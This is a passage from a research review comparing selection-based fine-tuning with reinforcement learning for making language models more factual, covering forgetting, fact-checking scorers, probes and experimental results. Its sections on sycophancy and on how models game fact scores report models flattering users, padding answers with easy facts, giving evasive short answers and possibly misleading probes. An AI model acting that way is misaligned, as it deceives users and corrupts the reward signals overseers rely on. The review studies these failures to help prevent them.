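Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap on a synthetic task. Each problem gives a range of integers, describes several steps (keep the even numbers, square them, reverse their digits) and asks for one number, such as the median of what remains. Chaudhry trained adapters on Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and with reward-ranked fine-tuning, using the same problems and checker for both. Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses and the success criterion before any training began. Reward-ranked fine-tuning got 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used a single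 published recipe, so poor tuning of the former is unlikely to explain the gap.

The main comparison used 73 training problems that the untrained model solved sometimes but not always. For the selection method, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each problem from the untrained model in a single round, then fine-tuned it on all the distinct correct ones.

| Training | Accuracy on 300 test problems |
|---|---|
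| None | 67.3% |
| Selection, one draw | 66.9% |
| Selection, three rounds | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

GRPO beat single-round selection by 10.9 points, and selection did no better than no training. GRPO also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points with two other sets of training problems, where both methods used the same number of sampled answers.

Most of GRPO's improvement with the 73 problems came from hard test problems. On the 100 hardest, the untrained model scored 29%, the selection models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%, depending on the training problems. Selection had few correct answers to hard problems to learn from. In a mixed set of 100 problems, the 34 hard ones supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. Chaudhry notes that limiting the number of answers per problem, as Singh and colleagues did, might narrow the gap.

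GRPO made the model reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally, but it didn't expand the set of problems the model could solve. The untrained model solved 98% of a sample of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

Three-round selection, which sampled each new round from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30% of the gap. That figure is rough, because rerunning the same test on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 70% reflects several differences combined, including reinforcement learning's use of wrong answers, higher learning rate, larger number of samples, and 300 rounds of sampling instead of three.

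These results probably differ from those of Xiong and colleagues mainly because of how often new answers were sampled. Their version of RAFT drew new answers at every iteration, as often as their GRPO did, and it rarely saw the same problem twice. Chaudhry's single-round selection made four passes over one fixed set of answers to 73 problems. A model trained that way has many chances to memorise solutions and gets no feedback on the mistakes it makes after training starts.

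Chaudhry didn't test selection with 300 rounds of sampling, a test that would show how much freshness explains. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) comes close to that test. It argues that, under the usual assumptions, GRPO amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers, and reports that such fine-tuning performs about as well as GRPO on grade-school mathematics and number puzzles. But the fine-tuning it tested uses wrong answers as well as right ones, so the result doesn't show that selection alone would match GRPO.

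All of Chaudhry's evidence comes from one synthetic counting task and one small model, with three runs per method. GRPO's improvement took about 25 GPU-hours of training on the 73 problems, compared with about six for single-round selection, though the six hours exclude the time spent sampling answers.

### Forgetting

Reinforcement learning may also do less damage to a model's other abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters on instruction following, multiple-choice general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured how much accuracy the models lost on other tasks.

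The worst losses came from fine-tuning on a larger model's correct answers. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on general knowledge this way, it gained 11.1 points on that task but lost an average of 38.5 points on the others. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. This suggests that training one model on another's best answers can be risky, although Dong and colleagues and Meta both did so with good results.

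Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, generated once before training, also caused much more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. They tested this with two Qwen models on instruction following and general knowledge. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference to forgetting, so the penalty doesn't explain why GRPO causes less of it.

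In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested separately how fresh samples and wrong answers affect forgetting. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions in four ways, using fresh or fixed answers, with or without wrong ones. Training on fresh correct answers alone caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, and adding wrong answers to a fixed dataset didn't help. This suggests that frequent resampling, rather than learning from rejected answers, helps preserve what a model already knows.

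They think this happens because fresh samples keep the model close to its starting point. They prove that keeping only a model's correct answers produces the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model among all distributions that are always correct. Each round of selection therefore moves the model toward the closest such distribution. In their experiments, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that this relationship didn't always hold in their own experiments.

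### From mathematics to facts

Nearly all of these comparisons use mathematics or counting, where a program can check the final answer exactly. The findings on forgetting are the most likely to apply to factual questions, since they come from several kinds of task, including general knowledge. The advice to resample often should also apply, though a slow fact-checker makes frequent resampling time-consuming.

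The findings on variety may matter less for factual answers. There can be many ways to solve a mathematics problem, and a model that loses some of them may fail on the next problem. But a model loses little by settling on one way of stating a birth year, since only one year is correct.

GRPO's gains on hard problems are also unlikely to carry over to facts that the model doesn't know. Chaudhry's model could already solve almost every test problem within 64 attempts, and correct reasoning on one counting problem helps with the next, whereas learning one person's birth date doesn't help with another's. Penalizing a wrong date just moves probability to the model's other guesses, which may all be wrong for an obscure person.

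Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offer an explanation of why fresh samples help, and it also predicts when they won't. A developer can fit a reward model to human comparisons and use it to score new answers, or train the language model directly on the comparisons with DPO. The new answers add no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same result if training is perfect and the two models can represent the same preferences.

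In practice, training on fresh samples worked better. On a summarisation task, Swamy and colleagues had the model write 25 summaries of each text, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. This beat DPO on the original human comparisons with the same starting model, loss and number of updates. They ruled out several explanations, such as a larger set of prompts, and settled on the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn to judge from limited data, and the language model can then learn from how the reward model ranks fresh samples.

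If so, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and fresh samples raised the win rate by only about one point. They also scored summaries by word overlap with a human-written reference, which a reward model can't predict without knowing the reference, and fresh samples brought no gain.

Short factual answers resemble these exceptions. A reward model that works from memory can recognise "1799" as correct only if it has learned the date, which is no easier than answering the question. When the checker can search the web, checking an answer is much easier than it is for the scored model to produce one, so fresh samples should be more useful. This is an extrapolation, since Swamy and colleagues tested only summaries. Their result supports selection as much as reinforcement learning, because ranking 25 fresh answers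 with a reward model is what reward-ranked fine-tuning does.

Long answers are a separate problem for GRPO, because it usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether the token belongs to a true claim or a false one. The four invented biographies of Anning, with precisions of 70%, 85%, 100% and 60%, have advantages of −0.58, +0.41, +1.40 and −1.24. The full-page biography has the lowest advantage, so training pushes down the probability of its 24 supported claims as well as its 16 unsupported ones. The one-sentence biography has the highest, so with factual precision as the score, GRPO would teach the model to write less, just as selection would.

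## The case that the scorer matters most: what can stand in for truth

People who think the scorer matters most point to cases like the one-sentence biography, which wins under both selection and GRPO. The score is the only information about truth that either method uses, so if it rewards brevity or flattery, the model will become brief or flattering. On this view, a developer should find a score that tracks truth before deciding how to train on it.

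Every scorer measures truth indirectly, through something that usually goes along with it, such as human approval, support in Wikipedia or the model's own consistency. Each scorer fails on different answers.

### Human preference

A reward model trained on human comparisons runs quickly because it doesn't look anything up. Its only information about truth comes from labellers' choices, which also reflect other preferences. Researchers worry most about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. If a user is sure that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, a warm answer that agrees may score higher than a blunt correction.

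Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in the HH-RLHF comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a regression to predict the human choice from them. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

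They then used the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. As $K$ rose, the selected answers were less likely to change to suit the user's suggestion or to repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem, which were two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Selection produced even less sycophancy when they added a request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model scored. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, repeating the user's mistakes became more common. This difference counts against the view that only the scorer matters, though the starting models and prompts also differed.

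A harder test used 266 common misconceptions and a model instructed to agree with them persuasively. The reward model preferred the persuasive falsehood to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. When the reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers from the sycophantic model for those misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. With a perfect scorer, about 25% would have been, presumably because some questions had no truthful answer among the 4,096.

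Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the results of selection can go either way. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Best-of-$K$ multiplies each answer's probability by $K\,u(y)^{K-1}$, where $u(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that score lower. The change in how often the model agrees is therefore

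$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_K}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] = K\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\big(g(y),\,u(y)^{K-1}\big)$$

Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a false belief, and these are spread evenly over the top half of the ranking. With $K = 8$, the selected answer almost always comes from the top half, where 40% of answers agree, so sycophancy doubles to about 40%. If the same answers were spread evenly over the bottom half, sycophancy would fall to about 0.2%. Selection that reduces sycophancy at a small $K$ can also increase it at a larger $K$, because a few agreeing answers at the very top of the ranking become more likely to be selected.

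Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests something false. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As $K$ grew, best-of-$K$ increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score when an answer agrees with a false belief. This would be easy to add to selection, but the developer would need to know which beliefs are false, which requires fact-checking.

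Other recent work suggests that human preference is a smaller cause of sycophancy than people had assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three preference datasets by how strongly they agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. When the user was wrong, the results varied by dataset. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

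In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. A developer who samples answers from such a model will get some sycophantic ones, and a scorer that neither rewards nor penalizes sycophancy will leave their share unchanged.

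Using a language model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Llama model against judges told to stress values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen as likely to favour sycophancy. The trained model wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often than models trained against judges that played those values down.

Preference is therefore a poor stand-in for truth, mainly because it is unreliable. In these tests it favours the correct answer on most questions but the false one on a large minority, and a developer can't tell from the score which questions are which.

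### Checkers that look things up

The automatic version of FActScore works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single-fact statements.
2. A search system finds passages about each statement in a trusted source, usually Wikipedia.
3. A language model decides whether the passages support the statement.

The result is the answer's factual precision. Min and colleagues check individual facts because a sentence is too coarse a unit to score. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

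The score rests on three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three. The equal weighting causes the most trouble in training, because a wrong drug dose lowers an answer's score by no more than a wrong middle name does.

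"Supported" also differs from "true". Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI, a web-searching assistant, that annotators had marked as unsupported. In seven cases, the annotators had to read the whole Wikipedia page to decide, often because the page didn't mention the fact. An actor may well have given money to charity even if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. In three other cases, the annotators had made a mistake.

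The automatic version estimated a model's average score with an error below 2%. That is accurate enough for comparing models, but selection compares individual answers to the same question. Scoring errors that cancel out over hundreds of biographies can still change which one of four is selected.

VeriScore, the checker that Chen and colleagues at Meta sped up for training, follows the same plan with two changes. It extracts only verifiable claims, skipping opinions and advice, and it searches the web instead of Wikipedia. These changes let it handle many more kinds of question.

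*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on the Chinese company Baichuan's medical model, describes a claim checker built for reinforcement learning. A small model extracts the claims, and a search agent consults medical sources until it can label each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. Different answers to one question tend to repeat the same claims, so the system stores and reuses its verdicts, reducing searches by about 85%. But the small model found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, and the system sometimes reused a verdict for a claim with a slightly different drug dose.

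*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes a simpler check that evaluates the whole answer at once. The system retrieves the documents most similar to the answer and gives them to a language model along with the question and the answer. The answer scores 0 if any part of it contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise.

When the documents don't address a claim, such as that Anning studied at Oxford, FActScore counts it against the answer but the contradiction check lets it pass. The contradiction check also ignores the number of errors. If every unsupported claim in the four invented biographies contradicted a document, the biographies with 3, 9 and 16 such claims would all fail, and only the one-sentence biography, which has none, would pass. The method relies on the KL penalty in reinforcement learning to keep answers informative, and plain selection has no such penalty unless the developer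 adds one.

### The model's own consistency

A scorer can also work without outside evidence. A birth year is more likely to be right if the model gives the same one every time it is asked than if its answer keeps changing. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* introduced FactTune, a method that turns this consistency into a score. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from an answer and rewrites each as a question, such as "When was Mary Anning born?" The original model then answers each question 20 times, and the system groups answers that mean the same thing.

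If 14 of the 20 answers give 1799 and six give 1801, the score can be the share of the largest group, 0.7, or the chance that two random answers match, $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The system averages the score over all the claims in the answer.

Neither formula uses the year the biography gave. A biography that says 1801 gets the same credit for this claim as one that says 1799. The score therefore rewards a model more for choosing subjects on which it is consistent than for getting a particular fact right. It also can't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time, so it would probably give the arthritis warning a high score.

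### Fact scores against human preference

FactTune is an early test of whether a factual scorer beats human preference. Llama-1-7B generated the training set, which had ten biographies of each of 288 well-known people. It also covered 150 medical conditions, with six questions about each and six answers per question. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher truth score became the preferred answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 288 people yield up to 12,960 pairs. The researchers first ran SFT on all the answers, then DPO on the pairs.

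They compared the resulting models with Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with conventional RLHF. All the models in the table are versions of Llama-2-7B, and the figures are for people and conditions that were not in the training set.

| Model | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 13.47 | 6.49 | 68.7% | 62.7% |
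| Llama-2-Chat (RLHF) | 21.41 | 6.30 | 77.4% | 61.9% |
| FactTune, consistency score | 11.74 | 3.51 | 78.3% | 70.6% |
| FactTune, FActScore | 19.32 | 2.76 | 88.0% | 80.9% |

With FActScore as the scorer, the hallucination rate on biographies was 12.0%, compared with 22.6% for Llama-2-Chat. On medical answers, it was 19.1%, compared with 38.1%. The biographies had only about two fewer correct facts than Llama-2-Chat's, so shorter answers explain little of the improvement.

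This comparison somewhat favors FactTune. Its models were trained on the two tasks in the test, while Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant. The test also used the same FActScore procedure as the training. When the researchers trained Llama-2-Chat on fact-scored pairs, its precision rose by less, from 77.4% to 82.1% on biographies and from 61.9% to 66.7% on medical answers.

The last two rows are better evidence for the importance of the scorer, because the two models had the same kind of training and differed only in how the answers were ranked. Ranking by FActScore gave almost ten points more precision and about eight more correct facts per biography than ranking by consistency. When the starting model was Llama 1, precision on biographies was nearly equal (81.2% with FActScore and 81.9% with consistency), but the model trained with FActScore stated 14.5 correct facts and the other only 9.7.

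A factuality scorer can also miss other qualities, such as fluency. GPT-4 judged the FActScore-trained model more fluent than the SFT model on 33 of 100 samples, and the consistency-trained model more fluent on 75. Every FactTune model was trained with DPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether simply fine-tuning on the best-scored responses would have produced the same gains.

### Signals from inside the model

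A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain information about whether a statement is true. Researchers can extract this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. Until recently, they mostly used probes to detect false statements or to steer a model as it generated text.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used probes as the scorer in reinforcement learning. The model they trained, Google's Gemma-3-12B, first answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the factual claims in the answers and checked them with web search. The researchers then trained one probe to find claims in the text and another to predict which of them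 Gemini had marked as false.

When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely. During training, these probes read the activations of the original, frozen model as it processed the new text. The model in training therefore couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations, though it could still learn to write text that misled the probes.

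Scoring a correction this way cost about one-ninetieth as much as having Gemini do it. The complete system, which picked the best of 32 corrections for each flagged claim, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which also improved the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. A developer who switched off the probes after training would therefore lose most of the benefit.

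The probes learned what counts as false from Gemini's web searches, so they approximate a fact-checker with less compute and are not an independent source of truth. Other recent work also uses a model's internal signals to judge answers. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a method called SWIFT that uses hidden states to choose the best of $K$ answers, and *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) takes its training reward from a model's attention patterns.

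### How models game fact scores

A fact score can rise without the answers becoming more useful. Models that Chen and colleagues trained on factual precision alone learned to give less detail and drift away from the question. FActScore's human annotators labeled irrelevant facts and removed them before checking the rest, but a score computed without this step gives full credit for true statements about the wrong subject.

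*Baichuan-M3* describes another trick, padding with easy facts. The full-page biography of Anning has 16 unsupported claims out of 40, a hallucination rate of 40%. If the model adds 40 safe statements, such as that Lyme Regis is in England and that fossils are found in rock, the rate falls to 20%, although all 16 unsupported claims remain. The paper also reports the opposite problem, in which a strict penalty for false claims pushed the model towards short, cautious answers.

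*Baichuan-M3* limits padding by grouping claims with nearly the same meaning and counting each group once. It then weights each group by how closely the claim matches a sentence in the answer, so that marginal details count for less. This stops a model from raising its score by paraphrasing one true fact ten times. The method may be less effective when a model pads its answer with ten different easy facts, because a simple claim that fills a whole sentence matches that sentence closely and gets a high weight.

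To avoid excessive caution, the reward penalises false claims only when the answer is otherwise good:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(R_{\text{task}})\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda(R_{\text{task}}) = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer meets a list of medical criteria. $R_{\text{fact}}$ is minus the weighted share of claims that the checker refuted or could not settle. At a task score of 0.75, this penalty is at less than 1% of its full strength, and at 0.95 it is at more than 99%. A model can't gain from giving a short, empty answer, because such an answer has a low task score.

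Baichuan compared three versions of the training. With no factual term, the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 8%. The medical criteria rewarded completeness, so the model added rarer details, which were more often wrong. A fixed penalty reduced hallucinations but greatly lowered the HealthBench score. The gated penalty brought the hallucination rate down to about 3.5% while keeping the score near 0.665. In the finished model, the factual term cut the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point out of 100.

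Baichuan used reinforcement learning throughout, but a developer could rank sampled answers with the same formula. Selection gives a model less opportunity to find new ways to exploit the formula in a single round, because the winning answer must be one of $K$ answers the model can already produce. Over many rounds, these exploits can still accumulate.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers often train reasoning models with a score that checks only whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't penalize false statements in the reasoning. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that this makes models hallucinate more. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without the large-scale reasoning training. R1 was far better at mathematics but answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for V3. On HaluEval, where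 the model chooses the factually correct answer from two options, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 70.6%. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that only V3 got right and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning.

The evidence against reinforcement learning in particular is weaker than it looks. Four of the six model pairs that Li and Ng compared involve smaller models that DeepSeek trained with SFT on R1's answers, without reinforcement learning. The one based on Llama-3.1-8B was truthful on only 8.8% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 26.4% for Meta's assistant version. If anything, this is also a warning about selection, since DeepSeek had filtered R1's reasoning answers before using them for SFT. Li and Ng also found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests.

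*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports more mixed results. Models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less, while SFT on another model's reasoning, or reinforcement learning without SFT first, increased hallucination. The paper also notes that DeepSeek reported better results for R1 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. So reinforcement learning on final answers can raise hallucination, but it doesn't always.

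Li and Ng also explain this mathematically. When a model is rarely right, most of its samples carry no learning signal, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal at all. They add that the model must keep its answers varied to find correct ones, which increases the risk of false statements. This step is doubtful, because answers became less varied as training went on in the mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues.

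They address this by changing the score. A checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question, and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores goes into the reward. Ordinary GRPO would make every sentence in a high-scoring answer more likely and every sentence in a low-scoring answer less likely. This method instead makes contradicted sentences less likely even in a high-scoring answer, and supported sentences more likely even in a low-scoring one.

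Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, this training raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 65.2% to 89.5%. It also did better on HaluEval than GRPO using only the final-answer score, with the same starting model and training data. That result supports the view that the scorer matters most more directly than the R1 and V3 comparison does. Adding the sentence scores to the reward without correcting individual sentences worked less well, which shows a limit of scoring whole answers. Reward-ranked fine-tuning can use only a total score for each answer, unless the developer edits out the false sentences.

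### What a checker's mistakes do

Suppose a checker passes 90% of true answers and 20% of false ones, and the developer keeps an answer only if it passes. If the model is right with probability $p$, the share of kept answers that are true is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

When the model is right 30% of the time, 27 true answers and 14 false ones pass for every 100 generated, so 66% of the kept answers are true. When the model is right 5% of the time, 4.5 true answers and 19 false ones pass, so only 19% of the kept answers are true.

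| Model right | Kept answers that are true | False answers the checker could pass for 90% of kept answers to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 23% |
| 50% | 82% | 10% |
| 30% | 66% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 19% | 0.5% |

The same checker is thus good enough for questions the model mostly gets right but nearly useless for those it mostly gets wrong. To be good enough for the hardest questions in the table, it would have to pass no more than one false answer in about 190.

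Sampling more answers (a larger $K$) makes it more likely that at least one passes, but a passing answer is still true only 66% or 19% of the time. The results are worse if the developer always keeps an answer, even when none passes.

Whether further rounds help depends on the kind of mistakes the checker makes. If its errors are random and the model learns perfectly, each round multiplies the odds of a true answer by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, so the share of true answers would rise from 5% to 19%, then 52%, then 83%. But if the checker makes the same errors every time, every answer it passes in the first round will pass again in later rounds, and the share will stay at 19%. Real checkers are probably closer to the second case, because they usually find the same evidence for the same claim.

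Reinforcement learning with the same checker would reward the same falsehoods.

### Reading the kept answers

Proponents of selection reply that people can read the kept answers before training starts. That is how Dong and colleagues discovered that their reward model gave higher scores to answers with emoji. Readers would also notice padding and off-topic answers without doing any research.

Plausible falsehoods are harder to catch. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception and a helpful answer that corrected it. Five people judged each pair, without the internet or any other way to check facts. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They also had the correct answer to compare against, which someone reading a set of kept answers wouldn't have.

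People do better with sources, but the work is slow. According to *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography. At that speed, checking 3,000 kept answers would take 450 hours. Min and colleagues found that two annotators working from Wikipedia agreed on about 90% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies, which would mean three or four disagreements per biography of roughly 35 facts.

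If careful readers removed 90% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones, a set that was 66% true would become 95% true, while a set that was 19% true would reach only 68%. If the readers had no sources and caught just half of the false answers, the second set would be 32% true even if they removed no true ones.

Readers can determine whether a set is worth using at all with much less work. Checking 100 randomly chosen answers against sources would take about 15 hours and estimate the share of true ones to within about ten percentage points. A developer who found that four in five were false could discard the set, or drop the questions about obscure people, before training the model on it.

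## Does it make answers truer? The experiments

A model trained on mostly true answers may still make false statements, so researchers have to check what it writes after training. Few have done this for reward-ranked fine-tuning, and their results range from an 11-point rise in factual precision to almost no change.

### Early evidence

The first experiments mostly tested best-of-$K$ during use, when a reward model picks the answer that the user sees. If this improves the answers a lot, the chosen answers contain something worth learning. But a model trained on them may not learn much of it, and in the AlpacaFarm experiment with human judges it learned little.

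Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", citing the passages they used. They ran SFT on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to comparisons between answers. With the largest version, people preferred the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 to a single answer from the SFT model 68% of the time, and preferred a PPO-trained model's answer to the SFT model's 58% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-$K$ was little better than best-of-$K$ alone.

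Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. A model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model can then evaluate the information collected with hindsight. The reward model had also learned mostly from SFT and best-of-$K$ answers, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. Nakano and colleagues also warn that the baseline matters, because carefully tuning the SFT model closed much of the gap they had originally seen between it and reinforcement learning.

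On TruthfulQA, the best-of-64 model gave truthful answers to 75% of the questions, and answers that were both truthful and informative to 54%. It beat GPT-3 but did worse than people. Nakano and colleagues ran this test only on best-of-$K$ models, so we can't tell from it whether PPO would have done better or worse. Much of the gain over GPT-3 may come from web search, which GPT-3 didn't have. But search could also mislead the model. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

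DeepMind's GopherCite came closer to reward-ranked fine-tuning. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher write tens of thousands of answers, each with a verbatim quotation from a web page. Human raters did the scoring at this stage, marking which answers were plausible and which were adequately supported by their quotations. The researchers then trained Gopher on the answers that met both criteria. They also fitted a reward model to human preferences and used it for reinforcement learning and for best-of-$K$. The table shows the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

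| Method | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on approved answers, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanation) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

On the explanation questions, Gopher scored 20.7% with only a few examples in its prompt showing it how to quote. Training on approved answers therefore helped a good deal, though part of the gain must come from learning to quote properly. Reinforcement learning added about ten points on both sets. Each figure rests on about 120 questions and has a margin of error of six to eight points, so neither lead is decisive by itself. Choosing among 64 answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. On the short questions, choosing worked better with the SFT model than with the one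 trained by reinforcement learning, and Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had made that model's answers less varied.

Answers supported by a source were often not true. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's best-of-16 answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative, compared with 21.2% for plain Gopher. GopherCite's answers were truthful less often than Gopher's (22.4% versus 31.0%) but informative more often, because it almost always tried to answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages this kind of mistake, because a truthful answer has nothing to quote if no web page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

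Meta's Llama 2 is the best-known model from this period trained largely by selection. *Llama 2* reports that the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50.18% for the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model to 64.14% for the chat version. Meta produced the chat version using ordinary SFT, several rounds of selection, safety training and finally PPO, so the gain can't be attributed to selection alone. The 34-billion-parameter chat model, which was trained on the larger model's selected answers, scored higher, at 67.20%.

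Some of the improvement may come from more cautious answers. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) retested the smallest chat model with a learned scorer, which marked replies such as "I'm just an AI, I don't have personal opinions or experiences" as correct. *Llama 2* also reports that after RLHF, the model gave more uniform answers to factual prompts, even at high temperatures, while its answers to creative prompts stayed varied. Uniform answers are convenient for users, but they can still be false.

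### Meta's study: training on the most factual of ten answers

Two studies from 2025 tested selecting responses by a fact-checker's scores and compared this method with DPO and GRPO. In the first, Chen and colleagues at Meta started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant that doesn't normally reason at length before answering. They used a larger model to write 7,000 fact-seeking prompts in the style of real users' questions, 3,000 of which they set aside for SFT.

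The SFT targets were the most precise of ten answers to each of these prompts, as scored by VeriScore. When the model wrote them, its instructions included two handwritten examples that showed it how to reason about facts first and then answer. The researchers then trained this SFT model further in two separate ways:

- For DPO, they drew ten answers to each remaining prompt and paired the two that differed most in precision. The gap had to exceed ten percentage points, and the lengths could differ by at most 10%. This left about 3,700 pairs.
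- For GRPO, the model kept writing new answers during training. Its main reward was precision plus a bonus of 0.1 if a language-model judge preferred the answer to one from the starting model.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions, including the biography prompts of Min and colleagues. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
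|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on the best of 10 | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT raised precision and lowered the detail level on all six sets. A smaller share of the model's claims were false, but its answers also contained about a quarter fewer true claims. This is a milder version of what happened with the one-sentence biography of Mary Anning, and it is to be expected when the scorer measures only precision. The loss of detail didn't seem to hurt the SFT model in GPT-4o's comparisons, where its answers were preferred about half the time.

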